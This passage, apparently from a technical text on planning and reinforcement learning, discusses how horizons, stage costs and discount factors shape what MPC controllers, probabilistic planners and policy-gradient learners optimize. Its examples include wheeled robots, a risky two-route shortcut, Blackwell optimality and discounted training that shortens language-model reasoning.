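An engineer can also check a given controller directly. Pannek and Worthmann (2011), in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, use a test that compares the planned cost before and after each step. If the planned cost always falls by at least a fraction α of the cost incurred in that step, the controller's total cost is at most 1/α times the optimum, or at most 25% above it when α = 0.8. The test can be too strict. In one of their examples, a three-step window worked in simulation but failed the test from some starting states, whereas a four-step window passed from all 128 states they tried. Checking the decrease in planned cost every two steps instead of every step proved that the three-step window suffices.

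### A parking problem that no finite window solves

Lengthening the window, the usual remedy when an MPC controller fails to reach its target, does not always work. Worthmann and Müller (2017), in *Quadratic costs do not always work in MPC*, showed that it never works for a common robot with two separately driven wheels, which can drive forwards and backwards and turn on the spot but cannot move sideways. The controller has no terminal conditions and uses the most common kind of stage cost, a quadratic one, which penalizes squared errors in position and heading and squared control inputs. For every finite window, there are starting positions arbitrarily close to the target from which the best plan is to stay put, so the robot never moves, although it could reach the target in finite time.

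A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the robot faces the right way but stands a small distance *d* to one side of the target. It can correct this by turning through an angle of about √*d*, driving a distance of about √*d*, turning back and reversing. These movements are much larger than the error they correct, and their squares add up to a cost proportional to *d*. Staying put adds a cost of *d*² per unit of time, or *Td*² over a window of length *T*. If the manoeuvre's cost is exactly *d*, staying put has the lower cost whenever *d* is less than 1/*T*. The robot therefore leaves errors below 0.1 uncorrected with a window of 10, and errors below 0.01 with a window of 100. The actual proof also rules out partial corrections.

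With an infinite window, staying put has infinite cost, so the robot moves. A companion paper, *On quadratic stage costs for mobile robots in model predictive control* (Müller and Worthmann, 2017), confirms that the infinite-horizon controller reaches the target and that a finite-horizon controller fails however large its quadratic terminal weight. In the rough calculation, a weight of *W* adds only *Wd*² to the cost of staying put, and the total is still less than *d* when *d* is small enough.

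Changing the stage cost does help. In *Model Predictive Control, Cost Controllability, and Homogeneity*, Coron, Grüne and Worthmann (2019) analyse a closely related system with a stage cost that squares the error in the direction that is hard to correct and raises the other errors and the control inputs to the fourth power. The manoeuvre then has a cost of about (√*d*)⁴ = *d*², so a long enough finite window makes it worthwhile however small *d* is. In *Model Predictive Control of Nonholonomic Mobile Robots without Stabilizing Constraints and Costs*, Worthmann, Mehrez and colleagues proved that a tailored non-quadratic cost also works for the wheeled robot.

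Rosenfelder, Ebel and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles*, extended both results to a simple model of a car and to robots with one or two trailers. They compared the successful controllers to a human driver who makes large forward and backward movements to park a little closer to the kerb. The designer's aim is the same with either cost function, but a controller with a finite window brings the vehicle all the way to the target only with the non-quadratic one.

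### Short-sighted probabilistic planning

Planners for problems with random outcomes can also limit which states they consider instead of how many steps ahead they plan. Trevizan and Veloso (2012) do this in *Short-Sighted Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* for problems in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Their planner keeps only the states the agent could reach within *t* actions and treats those at the edge as artificial goals, each with an estimate of the remaining cost as its tail value. It solves this smaller problem completely, follows the solution until it reaches an artificial goal, and plans again from there.

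When an action often fails but can be repeated, a *t*-step search runs out of steps after a few failures, while the short-sighted planner allows any number of attempts as long as the agent stays inside the region. If the tail values never overestimate the cost, Trevizan and Veloso's estimate for the current state is at least as close to the true cost as the estimate from a *t*-step search.

Their full algorithm, SSiPP, stores the costs it computes and reuses them as tail values, which prevents endless loops. If the agent kept returning to the same states without reaching the goal, their cost estimates would rise without limit. But an estimate that starts at or below the true cost cannot rise above it, so the agent must eventually leave the loop. Under the same conditions, the estimates converge to the true costs for the states that matter after enough runs. The proof assumes that the agent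 can reach the goal from every state.

Trevizan and Veloso, in *Trajectory-Based Short-Sighted Probabilistic Planning*, later defined the region by probability instead of distance. The region contains the states that some policy could reach along a single path with probability at least ρ, plus the possible outcomes of actions in those states. The planner can therefore look far ahead along likely paths and ignore unlikely ones close by.

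They tested it on the triangle tireworld, in which a car gets a flat tyre with probability 0.5 on every move and is stranded unless its location has a spare. The shortest route risks stranding the car, and only one policy is certain to reach the goal. On the largest problem, the optimal policy alone can lead to about 10<sup>70</sup> states. All planners started with tail values of zero. The version based on probability reached the goal in all 50 attempts at every problem size. On the largest problem, SSiPP with a region of eight actions succeeded in about 40 of 50 attempts, and UCT succeeded in 4.

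Success depended heavily on ρ. In a second set of runs, ρ = 0.5 again solved everything. On the largest problem, ρ = 1, which keeps very few states, succeeded in about 27 of 50 attempts, and ρ = 0.125, which keeps a much larger region, succeeded in only 19. The convergence proof does not apply to this test because stranded cars can never reach the goal, so the good results are only empirical.

### Learned tail values

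SSiPP stores a separate tail value for each state it has visited. Where states are continuous, as in robotics, a learning agent can instead train a neural network to estimate the tail value of any state. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023, works this way. It learns a model of its environment, uses the model to try out action sequences three steps long, and adds a learned estimate of all later reward.

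With such a short window, the tail makes up most of the surrogate objective. If γ is 0.99 and the reward is the same at every step, the first three steps account for 3% of the return and the learned estimate for the other 97%. The planner then mainly chooses among states to which the network assigns high values.

An error in the tail value enters the *H*-step objective multiplied by γ<sup>*H*</sup>. If the tail value is never wrong by more than δ and the model is exact, the argument behind the earlier loss bound gives

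$$\text{planning loss} \le \frac{2\gamma^H \delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, planning three steps ahead reduces the effect of a tail error by only 3%, and halving that effect takes 69 steps. Halving the network's error improves the bound by the same amount. A longer window also relies more heavily on the learned model, whose errors accumulate with each step.

A planner that compares many plans also tends to pick plans whose tail values it overestimates. Suppose 100 plans lead to equally good states, and the tail estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 too high on average. If one of the plans earns an extra reward of 1 within the window, the planner will choose it only about 8% of the time.

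Lin and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, found that TD-MPC2 and similar agents persistently overestimate values. These agents collect experience with the planner but learn the tail value of a separate policy network. That network often selects actions the planner has never taken, so the value estimates for those actions are based on little data. Keeping the policy network closer to the planner's actions reduced the overestimation and improved performance considerably, especially on simulated humanoids with 61 joints.

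Tail errors matter much less if the controlled system settles quickly. Kunisch and Pfeiffer analysed this for a class of control problems with a quadratic terminal cost. The state is already close to the target by the end of the window, so an error in the terminal cost has little effect there, and that effect shrinks further between the end of the window and the first action. If good control halves the deviation from the target in each unit of time, extending the window by one unit reduces their estimate of the resulting control error by about a factor of four. The result holds only if the starting state is near the target and the controller does not replan too often.

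## Discount factors chosen for convenience

A horizon ignores rewards after a fixed number of steps, whereas a discount factor gives each reward a little less weight for every step of delay. Designers often want the total reward and add a discount because the algorithm needs it. Setting γ to 0.99 makes a parcel delivered 100 steps later count for only 37% as much, though the designer has rarely decided that it is worth that much less.

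### Why algorithms want a discount

Discounting keeps the total reward finite in tasks without a deadline, and it also makes the Bellman equation easier to solve. The usual method, value iteration, starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to update the guesses. With a discount, each update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses approach the true values from any starting point. If the first guess is off by up to 100, reducing the error to 1 or less takes at most 44 updates at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. Without a discount, this guarantee no longer holds, and basic value iteration may never converge.

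Another reason comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from the rewards it receives. Rewards far in the future depend on many chance events, so estimates that include them are noisy. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that a lower discount factor γ reduces this noise but biases the estimates. They also measured this trade-off with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. On a small navigation task, the agent learned more slowly as γ rose, but when γ was below about 0.83 it settled on a policy with less long-run reward.

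### A chance that the world ends

Discounting is mathematically equivalent to a constant risk that the world will end. Suppose rewards are not discounted, but the world ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. A reward *t* steps away then arrives only if the world survives *t* steps, which has probability γ<sup>*t*</sup>. The expected total reward therefore equals the discounted total in the original world. A planner with γ = 0.99 acts like one that doesn't discount but expects a 1% chance of the world ending after each step.

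| γ | Chance of ending at each step | Discount horizon | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 steps | 6.6 steps |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps | 693 steps |

If γ is read as the probability of continuing at each step, the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the average number of steps before the process ends. The half-life is the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. Rewards beyond either point still count, and when γ is close to 1, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the discount horizon.

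The risk that the process will end is sometimes real. An engine can fail, or someone can switch a robot off for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, and then the discount belongs in the designer's objective. But a constant γ implies that the risk doesn't depend on the state or the agent's actions, which Dewanto and Gallagher note may be inaccurate. When there is no such risk, the planner still acts as if there were, and this can lead it to accept real dangers.

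### A risky shortcut

Consider a robot that earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. The designer wants the highest probability of reaching the goal. A safe route takes 50 steps and always succeeds. A risky route takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.7. Otherwise it leads to a dead end, a state from which the robot can no longer reach the goal. With γ = 0.99, the scores are

$$\text{safe: } 0.99^{50} \approx 0.605, \qquad \text{risky: } 0.7 \times 0.99^{5} \approx 0.666.$$

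The planner takes the risky route, so its planning loss is 0.3. If the world really had a 1% chance of ending at each step, this would be the right choice, because the robot would complete the safe route only 60.5% of the time.

The two routes have equal value when γ<sup>45</sup> = 0.7, or γ is about 0.992. More generally, the planner accepts a shortcut that saves *k* steps whenever the ratio of its chance of success to the safe route's exceeds γ<sup>*k*</sup>. At γ = 0.9, it accepts a shortcut that saves 45 steps even if the shortcut succeeds only 0.9% of the time. At γ = 0.999, it still accepts a 4.4% chance of a dead end to save those steps.

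In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) proved that discounting is harmless if every episode has the same length and the only reward comes at the end, because every policy's score shrinks by the same factor. If the robot received its reward at step 50 on either route, the safe route would score 0.605 and the other 0.424, and the safe route would score higher at any γ above zero.

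The ranking can change when success ends the episode early, as it often does in practice. For episodes of at most *H* steps, Adalat and colleagues showed that the discounted score is within ξ of the true success probability if

$$\gamma \ge (1-\xi)^{1/H}.$$

With 50 steps and ξ = 0.01, γ must be at least 0.9998. The policy with the best discounted score then has a success probability at most one percentage point below the best possible. But the episode ends after 50 steps anyway, so the designer can set γ to 1.

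### A goal the robot never reaches

Discounting can also make a planner put off a task forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot moves along a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5. It starts at 0 and should reach 5, where it can stop at no further cost. Each step takes it one position left or right, and a step from position *x* costs *x* + 1. A step left from 0 leaves it where it is.

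Walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at position 0 costs 1 per step without end, so its total cost is infinite. With discounting, the costs become

$$\text{stay: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{go: } 1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + 4\gamma^3 + 5\gamma^4.$$

At γ = 0.9, staying costs 10 and going costs 11.43, so the robot stays at position 0 forever. At γ = 0.92, staying costs 12.5 and going costs 12.08, so it goes. Its choice changes just above γ = 0.916. At γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at position 1 walks back to 0, because going back costs 11 and continuing costs 11.59. Replanning doesn't help, because exponential discounting gives the robot no reason to change its plan later.

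The problem arises because discounting makes an endless cost finite. The problem also requires steps towards the goal to cost more than waiting. If every step, including waiting, cost 1, a walk of *n* steps would have a discounted cost of (1 − γ<sup>*n*</sup>)/(1 − γ), which is always less than the cost of waiting forever, 1/(1 − γ).

Georgiev and colleagues proved that in any deterministic problem where the robot can reach the goal but can also go round in circles, the optimal discounted plan never reaches the goal for some costs and some discount factor. They recommend using real costs, such as time or energy, together with an action that ends the task at the goal. The total cost is then finite without a discount. They concede that a carefully chosen discount factor would avoid this problem, but consider this a heuristic.

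### How close to 1 is close enough

In both examples, raising γ far enough restores the right choice. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that this works in every MDP with finitely many states and actions. Some policy is optimal for all discount factors from a certain point up to, but not including, 1. Such a policy, called Blackwell optimal, also earns the highest long-run average reward per step and, in tasks that end, the highest total reward.

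Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the proof. For a fixed policy and starting state, the discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is therefore zero either for every γ or for only finitely many. Since there are finitely many states and finitely many policies without randomization, the ranking of these policies stops changing once γ passes some value below 1.

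Before that point, the ranking can change repeatedly. In one of their examples, the first action gives a reward of 1 at once, while the second gives 0, then 6, then −8, for a discounted value of 6γ − 8γ². The first action is best when γ is below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik showed that even with only two policies, the best one can switch any number of times. A designer who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.95 and sees no change in behaviour therefore can't conclude that the policy will remain best at higher values of γ. Raising γ can even make the policy worse, just as a deeper search can.

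No single discount factor works for every problem. In the build-or-work problem, a planner that discounts over an infinite future builds the machine only if *r*γ<sup>*n*</sup> exceeds 1, where *n* is the number of steps needed to build it and *r* is its yield per step. For a machine that takes 5 steps to build, γ must exceed 0.803 if the yield is 3, 0.981 if it is 1.1, and 0.9998 if it is 1.001.

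Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a general value of γ that is always high enough. It depends on the number of states, the largest reward, and how finely the model specifies its rewards and probabilities. For the six-position line, their formula gives a γ within about 4 × 10<sup>−68</sup> of 1, which ordinary computer arithmetic would round to 1, although anything above 0.917 works. The result is mainly of theoretical use. The number of digits in γ grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so linear programming with enough precision can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time.

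In practice, designers choose γ by trial and error. Dewanto and Gallagher found that the critical value of γ varied with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even within one family of tasks. They also warn against setting γ too close to 1, because policies with the same long-run average reward can differ in what they earn early on, and limited numerical precision can hide that difference.

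A high γ also makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart. For the machine that yields 3, building now is worth 17.7 at γ = 0.9, while working for one step and then building is worth 16.9, a gap of 4.4%. At γ = 0.999 the values are 2,985 and 2,983, a gap of 0.07%. If a neural network estimates these values with errors of 1% that differ between the actions, it will rank them correctly at γ = 0.9 but may not at γ = 0.999. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) likewise observes that raising γ towards 1 works particularly well when the gaps between actions are large.

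### Maximizing the average reward

For tasks that never end, a planner can do without a discount by maximizing the average reward per step:

$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right].$$

In the build-or-work problem, working gives an average reward of 1 and building gives 3, so the planner builds the machine. It would also build a machine that yielded 1.001, however long the machine took to build. There are several established planning and learning algorithms for this objective.

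Rewards earned in any finite period don't affect the average. A policy that wastes its first million steps scores as well as one that wastes none, provided they behave alike afterwards. In a task that ends, every policy averages zero, because the agent earns nothing afterwards. The safe and risky routes in the two-route problem would tie.

Dewanto and Gallagher suggest handling such tasks by sending the agent back to the start after each attempt. This can change the problem. If restarting takes no time and failure also ends an attempt, the safe route earns 1 per 50 steps, or 0.02 per step, while the risky route earns 0.7 per 5 steps, or 0.14 per step. The risky route's advantage is even larger than before, because the planner now maximizes successes per step instead of the chance of success per attempt. If the dead end holds the robot forever, the risky route averages zero and the safe one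 is better. Georgiev and colleagues proved that, in deterministic problems, an optimal plan for a single trip remains optimal under endless restarts only if the bonus for reaching the goal lies within a certain range.

A small change in policy can also make the average reward jump. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls into a dead end, where it earns nothing. Its average is 1 if it never risks falling, but 0 if it has even a one-in-a-billion chance of falling at each step, because it eventually falls. With γ = 0.99, both policies have a discounted return of almost exactly 100. Such jumps cause trouble for algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that many recent average-reward algorithms therefore assume that the problem has a convenient structure, which can be hard to verify even with a complete model.

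### Whether discounting defines an objective

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make a more basic objection. It concerns continuing tasks, such as routing internet traffic or cooling a data centre, with too many states for the agent to store a separate action for each. The agent instead uses function approximation, representing its policy by a formula or neural network with a limited number of parameters.

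Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can choose its action in each state separately, but may not exist otherwise. Suppose a cooling system's sensor can't distinguish state A from state B, so the controller must take the same action in both. If one action is better in A and the other is better in B, neither policy is best in every state, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

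The designer could settle this by averaging the discounted values over states, but must then decide how much weight each state gets. An obvious choice is how often the agent visits each state in the long run under the policy. If the agent starts in a state drawn with these frequencies, its expected reward is *r̄* at every step, so the weighted average is

$$\bar r + \gamma \bar r + \gamma^2 \bar r + \dots = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}.$$

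The discount factor γ now has no effect on the ranking of policies, and the objective is the average reward. γ still matters in Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately and never computes this weighted average across states.

The designer could instead weight states by how likely the agent is to start in them. Naik and colleagues reject this for continuing tasks because the agent may never return to its starting states, so those states deserve no special treatment. They accept that arbitrary weights may be useful in some applications but regard them as an extension of the standard problem. They recommend maximizing the average reward.

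This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Weighting by starting states gives every policy a single number, so maximizing it is an ordinary optimization problem. Dewanto and Gallagher, who also favour average reward, write the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods this way. They object that the best policy then depends on where the agent starts. That is a good reason to avoid the objective for a data centre that runs for years, but a weak one for a task with a natural beginning, such as answering a question. Naik and colleagues see no such difficulty with tasks that consist of separate episodes.

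### A factor missing from policy-gradient code

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. For the discounted return from the start, this direction is

$$\nabla J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

*Q*<sub>γ</sub> is the discounted return from step *t* onwards, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that makes the chosen action more likely. The discount inside *Q*<sub>γ</sub> reduces the weight of rewards that come long after the action, and the outer factor γ<sup>*t*</sup> reduces the weight of actions that come long after the start.

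Most implementations leave out the outer factor. With γ = 0.99, it would give a decision at step 500 less than 1% of the weight of the first decision, so the agent would hardly learn from the later decision. But without the factor, the update does not follow the gradient of the discounted return. In 2014 Philip Thomas asked whether it follows the gradient of some other objective.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the common policy gradient update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective. In their example, an agent makes two choices in a row, each controlled by its own parameter, and earns 1 only if both are right. The correct update contains a factor of γ for both parameters, but the common update omits it for the second. For any smooth objective, the slope along the first parameter must change with the second parameter at the same rate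 as the slope along the second changes with the first. The missing γ makes these rates unequal, so no objective has this update as its gradient. The proof holds for every γ below 1, although in some problems, such as those with a single decision, the missing factor makes no difference.

This needn't do any harm. In the two-choice example, the common update still makes both right choices more likely. Nota and Thomas, however, found a case in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. A single parameter sets the probability of choosing action A over action B in every state, and γ is 0. Always choosing A gives a reward of 1 at the first step and a total of 98 over the next two, while always choosing B gives −1 and then −98. But at the second step alone, the reward for B is 4 higher than for A.

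With γ = 0, the correct update uses only the first reward and moves towards A, which is 2 better there. The common update also gives full weight to the second decision, where B's advantage of 4 outweighs A's advantage of 2. The policy therefore moves towards always choosing B, which is the worst choice with or without discounting. This example is extreme and depends on the states sharing a parameter. If each state had its own, leaving out γ<sup>*t*</sup> would change the size of each adjustment but not its direction. Neural networks share parameters between states, so leaving it out can change the direction of their updates.

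Nota and Thomas also reviewed eight well-known algorithms from a popular software library, including PPO, TRPO and SAC. All the implementations left out the outer factor, but only one of the eight papers that introduced the algorithms acknowledged this.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) offers a more favourable reading of the common update. In episodic tasks, practitioners seldom want the discounted return, so the paper treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which has no outer factor. The two become the same as γ approaches 1. On this reading, what matters is how much bias the discount inside *Q*<sub>γ</sub> introduces.

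### Discounting to shorten reasoning

The preference for fast success was a mistake in the two-route problem, but it is sometimes useful. Language models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer mathematics problems, and every token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and money to generate. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used a discount to shorten this reasoning in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*.

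In standard training, the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as judged by an automatic checker. Ayoub and colleagues multiplied this reward by γ<sup>*K*</sup>, where *K* is the number of reasoning tokens. They proved that when γ is close to 1, the expected discounted reward is approximately

$$p\,\bigl[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr],$$

where *p* is the probability of a correct answer and *L* is the average length of a successful attempt. The first concern is accuracy, and length decides only between policies that are equally accurate. They also proved that, among any finite set of policies, a high enough γ selects the shortest of the most accurate ones.

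For language models, a high enough discount factor γ can be very close to 1. Suppose one way of answering is right 91% of the time and uses 200 tokens, and another is right 90% of the time and uses 100. The discounted reward favours the more accurate one only if γ is above about 0.9999.

Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by about 0.5–1%. The models sometimes left out formatting that the checker required, or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also limited how far training could move a model from a recent version of itself, since a model trained to be brief can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason.

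They trained four open models and compared each with a version trained without a discount:

| Model and test | Accuracy without → with discount (%) | Average tokens without → with discount |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 |
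| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Minerva | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 |

Responses became 13–43% shorter. Accuracy changed little on most tests and rose by about 10 percentage points on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems. Such gains are uncertain because the competition tests are small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement there amounts to 1.6 more correct answers.

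Accuracy stayed stable partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They tried several values, kept those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and picked the one that gave the shortest responses. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy. The results show that a suitable discount exists for these models and tests, and that the designer has to search for it.

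### Designers who really discount

So far the designer has mostly wanted an undiscounted total or average. But people often prefer to have good things sooner. For example, money received today earns interest, and a business may fail before a distant payment arrives. If the designer has such preferences, planning without a discount would be a mistake.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave this view a formal basis in the 1960s and early 1970s. He studied preferences over infinite sequences of outcomes that meet a few plausible conditions. Tiny changes to a sequence should not cause jumps in preference, and what happens in the first period should matter. The trade-off between outcomes in some periods should not depend on what happens in the others. If two sequences begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier should not change which is better. Together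 with some technical assumptions, these conditions imply that preferences rank sequences by a discounted sum of utilities, with a constant discount factor below 1.

The conditions imply discounting without assuming it, so anyone who wants to treat all periods equally must reject one of them. But they are consistent with any discount factor between 0 and 1, so they can't justify a γ of 0.99 that a designer chose because training was stable.

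In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) combines the standard axioms of expected utility with three more about decisions over time. The resulting discount factor can depend on the state and action, and can exceed 1 for some of them, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. A constant factor is a special case, and it can't represent every preference that satisfies the axioms.

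Pitis also showed that there is always a model with a constant discount factor that gives the best policy its correct value. That model can give other policies the wrong values. These errors don't matter if a planner can find the best policy exactly, but a planner that must choose among imperfect policies may rank them incorrectly.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that adding an additivity axiom to those of expected utility corresponds exactly to a discount factor of 1, which means no discounting. Replacing additivity with the condition that preferences about the future don't depend on the past allows a discount factor that varies from one transition to the next. Whether and how to discount therefore depends on which axioms the designer accepts.

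A varying factor can also describe real risks more accurately than a constant one. In the two-route problem, ordinary steps carry no danger, so their factor should be 1. The one risky step should have a factor of 0.7, the probability of avoiding the dead end. The safe route then scores 1 and the risky route 0.7, which are their true probabilities of reaching the goal.

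## When a shorter horizon gives better results

If a planner has an exact model and the right reward, and can solve the problem exactly, no other horizon or discount factor gives better results than the designer's own. But planners often work with a model estimated from limited data, or with a reward that only approximates what the designer wants. Looking further ahead can give errors in the model or reward more influence over the choice of action, so a more short-sighted planner may serve the designer better.

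### Two discount factors

Jiang and colleagues distinguish the evaluation discount, γ<sub>eval</sub>, which is part of the designer's objective, from the guidance discount, γ, which the planning algorithm uses. Their planner uses certainty equivalence, meaning that it estimates a model from data, treats the estimates as true, and finds the best policy for that model at γ. The planning loss still measures this policy's performance in the true model at γ<sub>eval</sub>.

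Suppose an agent chooses once between two options. Option A pays 10 immediately and option B pays nothing. Each then leads with probability 1/2 to a good state, which pays 1 per step forever, and otherwise to a state that pays nothing. With γ<sub>eval</sub> = 0.99, reaching the good state is worth 99 whichever option led there, so A is better by 10.

The agent doesn't know the probabilities and estimates them from 10 trials of each option. If B happens to reach the good state two more times than A, the estimated probabilities differ by 0.2. A planner with γ = 0.99 values that difference at 19.8, which is more than the immediate 10 from A, so it picks B. B leads by two or more 25% of the time. At γ = 0.9, reaching the good state is worth only 9, which is less than the immediate 10, so the planner picks A whatever the trial results.

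The lower discount factor helps here only because the two options have the same future. If B really led to the good state 80% of the time, B would be better by 19.7. The planner with γ = 0.99 would then choose correctly 77% of the time, and the planner with γ = 0.9 would never do so.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "planner overfitting" for behaviour that exploits errors in the model. This behaviour resembles overfitting in statistics, where a very flexible curve follows the noise in a small data set.

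### How discounting limits the choice of policies

Jiang and colleagues showed that the guidance discount controls how flexible the planner is. They fixed the states, actions and rewards, let the transition probabilities vary freely, and asked which policies are optimal for at least one set of probabilities.

At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so without ties, only one policy can be optimal. As γ rises, the set of possible optimal policies can gain members but never loses any. Unless the highest reward is available in every state, the set eventually contains at least *k*<sup>*m*−2</sup> of the *k*<sup>*m*</sup> policies, where *m* is the number of states and *k* the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, it grows from 1 policy to at least 256 of the 1,024.

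The proof that the set never loses a policy works by slowing the world down. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ for some transition probabilities, and take a higher discount factor γ′. Add a self-loop to every state, so that at each step the state stays the same with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\gamma/\gamma'}{1-\gamma}$$

and otherwise changes according to the original probabilities. Every policy's value in the slower world at γ′ is then (1 − γ)/(1 − γ′) times its value in the original world at γ. The ranking of policies is unchanged, so the same policy is still optimal. For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, α is about 0.91. The original probabilities then apply once every 11 steps on average, and all values are ten times as high. The construction doesn't work for a lower γ′, because α would be negative.

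A different construction shows why so many policies can be optimal when γ is close to 1. It uses a world where the action a policy prescribes leads permanently to the state with the highest reward, and every other action leads permanently to one with a lower reward. If γ is high enough, this permanent difference outweighs any immediate reward. A sufficiently wrong model can therefore make a far-sighted planner choose almost any policy.

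### A bound with two terms

Jiang and colleagues used this count of policies to bound the planning loss. Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and *R*<sub>max</sub>, and the planner has *n* samples of what follows each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{planning loss} \le \underbrace{\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}}_{\text{cost of the lower discount}} + \underbrace{\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}}_{\text{cost of the estimated model}}$$

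Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π<sub>γ</sub>| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ.

With the lower discount factor, the planner could lose value even if its model were exact, much as it could with a cutoff. This potential loss falls to zero when γ reaches γ<sub>eval</sub>. The loss from using an estimated model rises with γ, both because errors add up over more steps and because more policies can be optimal. Halving the loss from estimation takes four times as much data. The best compromise is often an intermediate γ, which moves towards γ<sub>eval</sub> as the data increase.

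The bound is too loose for choosing γ in practice. With γ<sub>eval</sub> = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 90 *R*<sub>max</sub> from the lower discount alone, when the maximum return is 100 *R*<sub>max</sub>. Arumugam and colleagues evaluated the whole bound for problems with 10 states and 2 actions. It was lowest at γ = 0 when *n* was below about 50,000, and at γ = γ<sub>eval</sub> when *n* was above about 900,000. It was lowest at an intermediate discount only between these values. In actual problems, an intermediate discount is best with far less data.

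### Tests on random problems

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five different states, and the average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The evaluation discount was 0.99. For each MDP, they created 1,000 data sets of each size (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories), and each trajectory consisted of 10 random actions. The smallest data sets contained an average of 2.5 samples per state-action pair, and the largest contained 25.

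The planner estimated rewards and transition probabilities from these data and found the best policy for each of 11 guidance discounts γ from 0 to 0.99. In a typical MDP, the loss fell as γ increased from 0, then rose again before γ reached 0.99. The best guidance discount increased with the amount of data in almost every MDP. With 50 trajectories, its average across all the MDPs was still below about 0.65.

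A shorter horizon can also help when the model is exact but the planner can't solve it exactly. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT on RockSample, a standard planning problem with hidden information, in which episodes last hundreds of steps. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision, an intermediate planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. The search tree is in effect a model estimated from samples, so planning with it can go wrong in the same way as planning with a model learned from scarce data.

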